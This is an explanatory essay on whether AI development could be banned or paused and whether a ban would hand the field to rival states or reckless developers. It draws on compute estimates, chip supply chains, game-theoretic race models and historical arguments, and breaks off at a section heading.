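# Whether AI development can be stopped or banned, and whether a ban would leave it to malicious actors

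## What a ban on AI development would forbid

A ban on AI development is a law that prohibits developing a defined kind of AI system and penalizes violations. It either has no end date or ends when stated conditions are met. Neither the United States nor China, where the leading developers are based, had such a law at the end of 2026, though that year the idea moved from open letters to a bill before the US Congress.

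Critics raise two objections to a ban on AI development. One is that a ban cannot work because too many governments, companies and research groups are able to build advanced AI. The other is that careful developers would stop while careless or malicious ones carried on. Dario Amodei, who has a commercial interest in opposing a ban because he heads the AI company Anthropic, endorses both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. The strength of each objection depends on what the ban would forbid, and understanding that takes some knowledge of how developers make these systems.

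### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the best of its time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one in late 2026. To build a frontier model, a company needs specialised chips, a very large amount of data, algorithms (the methods for learning from the data) and people who can make these work together.

The model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. In the first stage, pretraining, the chips run data through the model, compare its predictions with the actual data, and repeatedly adjust the parameters a little to reduce the error. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Running the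 finished model to answer a question is a separate activity called inference, which anyone with the parameters and suitable hardware can do. Some developers publish their models' parameters, which makes the models open-weight, and governments cannot then use the law to recall the copies.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. It is estimated by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run, and the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a hundred thousand of them running for 150 days at 40 per cent of full speed would perform about 5 × 10²⁶. Frontier runs are at least of that order of magnitude. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still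 Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at a single site in Texas.

Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before a training run begins, while nobody can calculate a system's intelligence in advance. But algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability each year, so a fixed limit allows more capable systems over time.

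The ingredients also differ in how easily a government can control them. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and people can move, but chip production is easier to control. The forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now* says it is "easy to hide a datacenter, hard to hide a silicon fab" (a chip factory). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, reports that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. One of those machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by Fithian and two Berkeley colleagues. Controlling chips already sold and scattered across the world is considerably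 harder, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out.

### Five policies that go by the name of stopping AI

A literal halt to AI would end all AI research, including a student's training of a small image classifier at home. No prominent figure proposes this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the book's website, they write that a ban could leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars alone, and they favour exceptions for medical AI. A literal ban would also be impossible to enforce. Fithian and his colleagues concede in Mint that a person training a small model on one computer may be impossible to detect.

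The proposal with the widest support is much narrower. It would ban superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people have signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry also signed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with a permanent ban and prison terms of up to 20 years.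 Its definition of superintelligence is broader than the usual one because it also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to enforce because inspectors cannot tell before a training run whether it will produce a superintelligent system. A workable law has to forbid something measurable that comes earlier, and the usual candidate is training compute. A compute cap makes any training run above a set number of FLOP illegal. Few people want a cap for its own sake, but larger plans rely on one, including the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

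A pause, or moratorium, is a halt meant to be temporary, whether imposed by a government or adopted voluntarily by a company. In the best-known request for one, an open letter in March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, for at least six months. Even people who signed it had doubts. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reported that no participant in a debate later that year would defend the six-month version. Companies needed about six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, and chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress might jump when training resumed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about safety. He now wants developers to slow down, but says this does not mean halting training. One of his measures, according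 to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

A company that wants to halt its own AI development for weeks or months can do so without anyone's permission. UA.News reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, while smaller research runs continued. Getting every leading firm to halt together is harder, but it requires agreement among only a small number of organisations and no searches of personal computers. Stopping all AI research everywhere is very probably impossible. The serious dispute is about halts between these extremes, which would have to last for years and bind people who oppose them.

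Restricting chips is the newest answer to that problem. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and would instead make inference-only chips, which run approved models and are of no practical use for training. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and a co-author of the plan, calls for the moratorium to be immediate, indefinite and international. The plan assumes that the United States and China both sign. Like every control on training, it would also come too late if a dangerous model already existed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains that governments would then have to control who runs the model.

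### The two arguments as premises

The argument from impracticality runs as follows.

1. Many actors can build the forbidden kind of AI, or soon will be able to.
2. Each of them gains by building it, whatever the others do.
3. Other parties cannot reliably see breaches, or cannot punish them.
4. So somebody will build it in spite of the ban.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the threshold, because thousands of groups can train some model but very few can train one that outperforms Astra.

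Supporters of a ban mostly dispute the second premise. If superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builder, then nobody gains by building it, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who call the race unstoppable have not taken this in. The case for a hardwired pause rests on a weaker assumption. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that he and his co-authors consider a case in which each of the two powers wants to pause provided it can confirm that the other is pausing too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating even when the other keeps its word. In an assurance game, everything depends on the third premise and on verification, the means of checking that the other party is keeping an agreement.

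In a simple model, an actor benefits from breaking the ban when *g* > *p* × *c*, where *g* is what it gains, *c* is what it loses if the others find out and respond, and *p* is the chance that they do. If *p* is close to zero, almost any gain will tempt somebody. Fithian argues optimistically that *p* rises steeply with the size of the violation, since a cheat who wants to pass the frontier has to run many chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. Krueger claims that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips, but that figure comes from the proposal's own analysis, and no government has tried to do this. Fithian also says that the tools for checking what a chip is doing are still in development.

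The selection argument has different premises and a stronger conclusion.

1. Developers who care about safety obey the ban.
2. Developers who care little about safety do not.
3. Those who disobey go on to build the forbidden AI.
4. So the ban puts that AI in worse hands than if there had been no ban, and raises the danger.

The selection effect is the change in who does the work. If the first argument is sound, a ban fails to prevent the technology, though it may still delay it by some years. If the second, the selection argument, is sound, the world would be better off without the ban. The selection argument also depends on the first, because its third premise requires violators who are able to develop the technology. If everyone capable of reaching the frontier obeys the ban, the careless developers who remain cannot reach it.

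People on several sides take the worry seriously. Nora Belrose's 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* rests partly on it. Fist, Khan and colleagues think some preparation for a slowdown is sensible, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they make it a design rule that no measure should systematically disadvantage "more cautious labs and countries".

### Who the malicious actors are

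The word "malicious" covers at least four groups, with very different means.

Rival states have the most money and the least fear of foreign courts. They need not be malicious, since a government may sincerely regard its own project as defence. A state can refuse to join a ban and build openly, or sign the ban and build in secret. The discussion is mostly about China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not follow close behind and learn from American work. On that estimate, if China stayed outside a ban, its developers would continue somewhat more slowly once the Americans stopped.

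Reckless companies want profit or fame and take risks with other people's safety. Domestic law works well against them because they have offices, bank accounts and staff who do not want to go to prison. They can avoid a ban by moving to a country without one, or by training on computers there. This is displacement, in which forbidden work moves to another country, organisation or hidden site instead of ending. Belrose, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, expects illegal laboratories to do this and to put much less emphasis on safety than legal ones.

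Some researchers would break a ban because they want superintelligence to exist or think that no state has the right to forbid it. They have the skill but seldom the hardware, so the harm they can do is indirect. They can take a job in a country that hasn't joined the ban, leak a model's parameters, or publish a method that reduces the compute others need.

Criminals and terrorists are the malicious actors least likely to train a frontier model. They will rent, steal or download one that somebody else has trained. A ban on training would reduce the supply of stronger models for them to misuse, but it would not affect the open-weight models already in circulation. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against malicious uses of AI, and a ban would hold back those defences too. The argument that a ban would leave AI development to malicious actors therefore depends far more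 on rival states and runaway companies than on criminals or terrorists.

### Questions to ask of earlier bans

Governments and scientists have tried to stop dangerous technologies in biology, nuclear physics and cryptography, and the results are the best evidence on both arguments. Comparing these cases requires asking the same questions about each.

1. What exactly did the rule forbid? It may have covered research, possession, use, export or a single ingredient, and a rule against use can leave the research untouched.
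2. Who obeyed, and had they wanted the technology in the first place? Obedience is cheap for a country that never planned to build it.
3. Who did not obey, and did they refuse openly or cheat in secret?
4. How far did the violators get? A failed programme and a working weapon are both breaches, but they are very different dangers.
5. Did the total danger rise or fall, compared with what would probably have happened without the rule?

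The fifth is the hardest, because nobody can see what would have happened without the rule, and counting violators does not settle it. A ban that one state breaks may still have reduced the danger if ten others would otherwise have built the same weapon, but it may have increased the danger if that state continued because its rivals had stopped.

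## The claim that a ban leaves the field to the worst actors

### Joy's proposal and its critics

In his April 2000 Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed that humanity give up whole fields of research. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms) and robotics would produce things able to copy themselves, such as an engineered plague or a species of robots that replaces people. He considered building defences against them, but thought that developing the defences would be at least as dangerous. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", his term for not developing the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

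Joy thought relinquishment would be hard but possible to enforce. He wrote that governments could separate military from civilian nuclear work reasonably well and detect weapons tests by their radioactivity. But companies were developing the new technologies for the market, so inspectors would have to look into ordinary businesses and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. He also wanted engineers to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on violations.

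The philosopher Max More replied in May with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which made the argument from impracticality. He called Joy's thinking about relinquishment unrealistic and asked how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group. In October the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had helped alert Joy to the dangers, added the selection argument in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He argued that if society abandons broad areas of technology, the work will continue underground without ethics or regulation, and the expertise will belong to "less stable, less responsible practitioners" such as terrorists. In a piece for CIO Magazine, which the Foresight Institute excerpted, he wrote that secret government programmes could also make dangerous applications dominant.

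Critics of AI bans still repeat Kurzweil's argument, but he did not oppose every prohibition. He disagreed with Joy about how much to forbid, and favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. A ban on superintelligence that allows chatbots and medical AI is arguably closer to the bans Kurzweil accepted than to those he opposed. But the research that leads to superintelligence may be the same research that improves the permitted products.

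Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had made a similar argument seven years earlier. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that progress towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He wrote that advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He did not claim that whoever got them first would be worse. He assumed that frightened governments would still value the advantages, an assumption that supporters of a ban dispute.

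In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) argued that regulating AI research is impossible without "empowering the worst nations on earth". He wrote that if the United States gave up AI alone, rogue states would have more reason to develop it. In his view, a worldwide agreement would meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and it would be harder to check because there are many routes to strong AI and research "can be done in a garage". He also dismissed Joy's oath, arguing that many scientists would refuse to take it, employers and defence ministries would tempt the others to break it, and nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will matter.

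McGinnis's idea of AI being built in a garage is badly out of date for frontier AI, which now takes on the order of a hundred thousand specialised chips. His point about rogue states holds up better, since a government can afford the chips.

In their survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy found that most writers rejected broad relinquishment, and they rejected it too. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) They knew of no case in which humanity had permanently given up a general-purpose technology comparable to AGI, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect it to happen. They also cited the sociologist James Hughes, who predicted that outlawing a technology would only move it to other countries. They still generally supported regulation, because an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible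 outcomes. They noted that cutting-edge research usually takes large investments, which even a modest surveillance effort might detect.

### A worked example

None of these writers calculated whether a ban that left only bad actors developing AI would raise the total danger. A simple example with made-up numbers shows what such a calculation involves.

Suppose two developers are trying to build superintelligence. If the cautious one builds it first, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. If the careless one does, the chance is 40 per cent. Without a ban one of them is certain to succeed, and the cautious developer has an 80 per cent chance of being first. The total risk is then

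0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16, or 16 per cent.

Suppose a ban stops the cautious developer, but the careless one carries on and succeeds with probability *q*. The total risk is then 0.4 × *q*. As in the selection argument, anybody who builds superintelligence under the ban is more dangerous than the average builder without it. But the total risk is still lower than without the ban if *q* is below 40 per cent (0.16 ÷ 0.40). The careless developer's chance of getting there first was 20 per cent without the ban, so the ban would raise the total risk only if it more than doubled that chance. If enforcement cut *q* to 10 per cent, the total risk would be 4 per cent, a quarter of the risk without the ban.

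In the selection argument, a ban increases the danger because the remaining builders are worse. That conclusion follows only if *q* is high enough.

The example so far assumes that if the careless developer fails, nobody ever builds superintelligence. A ban with an end condition would let the cautious developer return. Suppose it returns whenever the careless one has failed, and that safety research in the meantime has halved its risk to 5 per cent. The total risk under the ban is then 0.40 × *q* + 0.05 × (1 − *q*), and the break-even value of *q* falls to about 31 per cent. If the cautious developer's risk is still 10 per cent after the delay, the break-even value is only 20 per cent. A temporary ban is therefore easier to justify if safety research continues while it lasts.

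The example also leaves out the benefits of superintelligence, which a permanent ban would forgo. Kurzweil, who weighs such losses heavily, asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might one day misuse the technology.

### What would make a ban backfire

In the example, the cautious developer's lead helps hold the careless developer's chance down to 20 per cent. If a ban removed the leader and nobody policed the careless developer, it could take as long as it needed. Given enough time, *q* would approach 100 per cent and the total risk would approach 40 per cent. The selection argument is therefore strong against a ban that binds only one country or only the companies that volunteer, but much weaker against a ban that keeps the necessary chips away from everyone.

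A ban could raise *q* further by displacing engineers and unused chips to a country without one. A state that had not been trying to develop the banned AI might also start because its strongest competitor had withdrawn, as McGinnis expects.

But careful developers also help careless ones catch up. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they could not learn from American work, which suggests that stopping the leader slows its followers. Joy admired the American decision to give up biological weapons for a similar reason, because they took enormous effort to create but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. If a responsible developer is the main supplier of an irresponsible one, banning the responsible developer lowers *q*. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI, and it probably depends on how many chips and engineers can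 leave.

A ban could also backfire by stopping defensive work. Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, argued that the surest way to be without defences is to give up research in broad areas. He cited computer viruses, which he said programmers had largely contained because responsible people had wide access to the relevant knowledge. Restricting that knowledge, he wrote, would have slowed their response. In the worked example, if a ban on defensive research raised the careless developer's risk from 40 to 60 per cent, the break-even *q* would fall from 40 to about 27 per cent.

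How much defensive work a ban stops depends on its wording. If it covered only superintelligence, security researchers could still use existing models to find and repair software flaws. The comparison with viruses is also weak, because computer viruses rarely kill anyone and their victims can recover and improve their defences. Kurzweil granted in 2000 that computer viruses are less lethal than biological ones, but he thought this strengthened the comparison, because he expected society to respond far more intensely to something that could kill on a large scale.

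The selection argument also depends on what happens after a careful developer wins. McGinnis wanted the US government to use panels of scientists, like those that award medical research grants, to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not decide on its own to harm people. He argued that if friendly AI kept a head start in computing power, it could help find ways to prevent the dangers of other kinds of AI, though he admitted that this was not guaranteed.

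The worked example assumes this point in his favour. It counts only the risk from the first builder, as though a success by the cautious developer would prevent the careless one from ever building. If the first success protects nobody, both developers eventually build and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 46 per cent. A ban that stopped only the cautious developer would then lower the risk to 40 per cent, even if the careless one were certain to build. For the ban to be harmful, a cautious developer who built first must be able to stop or neutralise everyone else. That is close to enforcing a worldwide prohibition after superintelligence exists, and people who think a ban is unenforceable today need to explain why it would be easier then. Their best answer is that the winner would have a superintelligence to help enforce it.

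Harm might also come from a project that succeeds, because a dictator could do terrible things with an obedient superintelligence. This is a large part of why McGinnis and Amodei do not want authoritarian states to lead. McGinnis argues in *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in Law & Liberty, that less free societies are more likely to develop malevolent AI because researchers there face less criticism for doing so. If deliberate misuse raised the careless developer's chance of a disastrous outcome to 80 per cent, the total risk without a ban would be 24 per cent and the break-even *q* would be 30 per cent. Compared with the original example, a leaky ban would be harder to defend, but a ban that held would prevent more harm.

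### If every builder is equally dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it hardly matters whether a careful or a careless developer builds superintelligence. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they write that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds it with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. On this view, a responsible American company and a reckless dictatorship would produce the same result.

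The worked example comes out very differently with numbers like theirs. If the risk is 90 per cent for the cautious developer and 95 per cent for the careless one, the total risk without a ban is 91 per cent, and a ban reduces it unless the careless developer is more than about 96 per cent likely to succeed. If the two are equally dangerous, any chance that nobody builds reduces the risk. At the opposite extreme, if the cautious developer is perfectly safe, the risk without a ban falls to 8 per cent, and a ban does harm once *q* exceeds 20 per cent. Much of the dispute over selection is therefore about how much a developer's care reduces the risk.

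Adler, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares regard alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend) as solvable in principle. They worry that developers may get only one attempt with a superintelligent system. Engineers usually make a new machine safe by studying its failures, and even a conscientious company cannot do this if it cannot survive the first failure.

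This is a good answer to the selection argument for anyone who accepts their estimate of the danger. But that estimate is the most contested part of their case, and someone who believes the best companies would cause a disaster only one time in ten has no reason to accept the answer. The answer also doesn't show that a ban would work. If a violator is almost certain to succeed, a ban achieves little beyond a short delay. And the answer covers only superintelligence. People can control weaker systems well enough to use them for repression or crime, so it matters a great deal who has those systems.

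### How competition affects care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats care as a choice that developers make under competition, whereas the selection argument treats it as a fixed trait of each developer. In the paper's model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds first, and it succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

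A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is an additional risk *ε* of disaster in the races that it would have won anyway, and with *n* equal teams it wins one race in *n*. The gain and the cost balance when

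*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. More teams mean less safety, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from its own recklessness.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows the capabilities of all the teams. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with *e* = 1.

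| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 10 | 5 teams, *μ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More competitors generally make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when five teams compete.

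In the model, a ban that reduced the race from five developers to two would make those two more careful in most circumstances. A single violator would have no rivals, and so no competitive reason to skimp on safety. This counts against the selection argument, which assumes that the developers who carry on will be at least as reckless as before.

This is limited reassurance, because every team in the model understands the danger and none prefers a disaster to a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other enough to have that preference, but leave them out of the analysis. They also leave out developers who do not believe in the danger. These are the people Kurzweil and McGinnis worry about most. A developer breaking a ban also has a new reason to hurry, because inspectors may find it before it finishes.

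The effect of secrecy is less obvious. Kurzweil thought that driving research underground would make it more dangerous, but in the model the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Hidden projects might therefore race less fiercely than public ones. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. They prefer to reduce the number of teams by encouraging groups to merge, which, unlike a ban, would keep careful developers working.

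## Who could carry on building, and how falling costs add to them

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger depends partly on how many teams are racing. In practice, that number depends on what the teams would have to build. A training run takes chips, money, electricity and skilled people, and the need for the first three rises steeply with the size of the run.

The table gives rough requirements, assuming as before that an H100 runs for 150 days at 40 per cent of full speed. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. For electricity, the table uses OpenAI's average of about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent (the computing power of one H100). That average comes from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs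 to AI.

| H100s | Training compute in 150 days (FLOP) | Price of the chips | Power | A model of about that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 × 10²² | $500,000 | 17 kW | A small research model |
| 800 | 4 × 10²⁴ | $25 million | 0.9 MW | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) |
| 4,000 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $125 million | 4.4 MW | GPT-4 (2023) |
| 100,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $3.1 billion | 110 MW | Grok 4 (2025) |

These prices leave out buildings, networks, staff and experiments. Experiments are a large expense. Epoch AI estimates that they used most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that final training runs used only a minority.

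### American companies

Five American companies clearly have enough chips for a run on Astra's scale. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The DeepMind figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

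Many other chips exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. It concludes that the five leading developers probably used less than half. The rest were used for tasks such as choosing what people see on Instagram or serving cloud companies' customers. In theory, those chips could support sixty to a hundred runs of Astra's size.

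Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A newcomer with a few billion dollars could also rent compute, but mostly from companies under the jurisdiction of American courts.

The number of developers depends heavily on the compute threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. They came from 12 developers, of which seven were American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. Among the models whose compute Epoch could estimate, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. These figures are estimates, and another 22 models might have passed the lower threshold.

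*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow faster and faster until 2028. In the same forecast, the number of models within a factor of ten of the year's largest stays at about 15, with a wide margin of error. So only a few developers remain at the frontier, while more and more can do what frontier developers did a few years earlier.

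### Chinese developers

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which draws on Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that the two countries' models perform almost equally well. The two findings are compatible, because models a few months apart can have very similar test scores.

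Chinese companies have stayed this close with far less training compute. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese firm Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on an index of general capability in late 2025, after a training run of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, scored 150 with an estimated 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about sixteen times as much, though that estimate is speculative. Learning from American models probably explains some of the difference.

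China's main weakness is chips, partly because the United States has restricted exports of the best ones since 2022. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips. It cost about $6.4 billion, draws 170 megawatts and holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with 104,000 expected by the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. It would still almost be enough for one run on Astra's scale.

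Huawei's chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. Developers can still train models on domestic chips at extra cost. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as unsettled.

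Chinese AI firms also have less money than American ones. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Caixin Global reports that private investment in American AI was 23 times China's, but that comparison leaves out the Chinese state, which could decide to pay for a frontier training run by itself.

China could therefore carry on building. The draft treaty paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the paper expects the next developer to take perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

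### People who download a model

A group with a good open-weight model can skip pretraining and adapt the model to its own purposes with much less compute. How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones therefore shows roughly how capable a model such a group can start with.

That lag has averaged four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch comparison found a lag of three months. The gap is somewhat larger for hacking skills, which Epoch AI put at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. Earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but judged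 it well short of the strongest closed American models.

Anyone who had downloaded the files before a ban would therefore still have a model only months behind the frontier at the time of the ban. But a group that wanted a much stronger model would have to train one or wait for a developer outside the ban to publish one.

### Governments and intelligence agencies

Any rich government can afford a frontier training run, but there is little public evidence of governments training their own large models. The best-documented case is Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, which trained its Metabrain model with about 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's rough estimate. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, counts 14 national supercomputing centres and 60 "intelligent computing centres" in China in 2023. That count does not show how many AI chips the centres hold or whether anyone trains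 large models on them.

Even less is publicly known about intelligence agencies, and there is no good evidence that one has trained a model near the frontier. An agency would keep such a project secret, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule one out. But the project would need roughly 100 megawatts of power and engineers with some of the world's scarcest skills. Buying or adapting a commercial model, as any large customer can, requires much less.

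A government could also take over a company in its territory, along with its chips and staff. Only the United States and China have companies near the frontier. Other states would have to build their own data centres, which they could do quickly if somebody sold them the chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months, and that the shortest planned time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. A state that stayed out of a ban might therefore go from buying chips to training within a year.

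### Universities, small groups and the number of researchers

A university with $25 million to spend on chips could manage a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, and a small group with $500,000 could manage one about a fiftieth of that size. Neither could manage a run close to the size of Astra's.

They could still contribute ideas, so it matters how many people understand frontier research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates between a few thousand people, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, and tens of millions, counting every software engineer and AI chip company employee. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. The sector's research and engineering staff grows by about 23 per cent a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

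A government could keep track of tens of thousands of people, but they do not all live in one country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per inhabitant.

The best evidence that small groups matter is Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which catalogued 36 innovations behind the pretraining of two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. The inventors of the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, used one machine with eight chips, which together had less than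 a tenth of the computing power of one H100.

About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, or more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. He and Barnett work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which wants AI development halted, so they had no obvious motive to make research look hard to stop.

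But Barnett could count only published experiments, so his totals omit failed attempts, whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep secret, and often the later work of testing an idea at full size. These omissions matter because many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, as engineers in the industry told an interviewer whom Scher cites. A group with eight chips might invent a better method but be unable to confirm that it was better. However, Barnett points out that researchers short of chips would use them more carefully, so a limit might stop fewer innovations than his count suggests.

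### How fast the requirements fall

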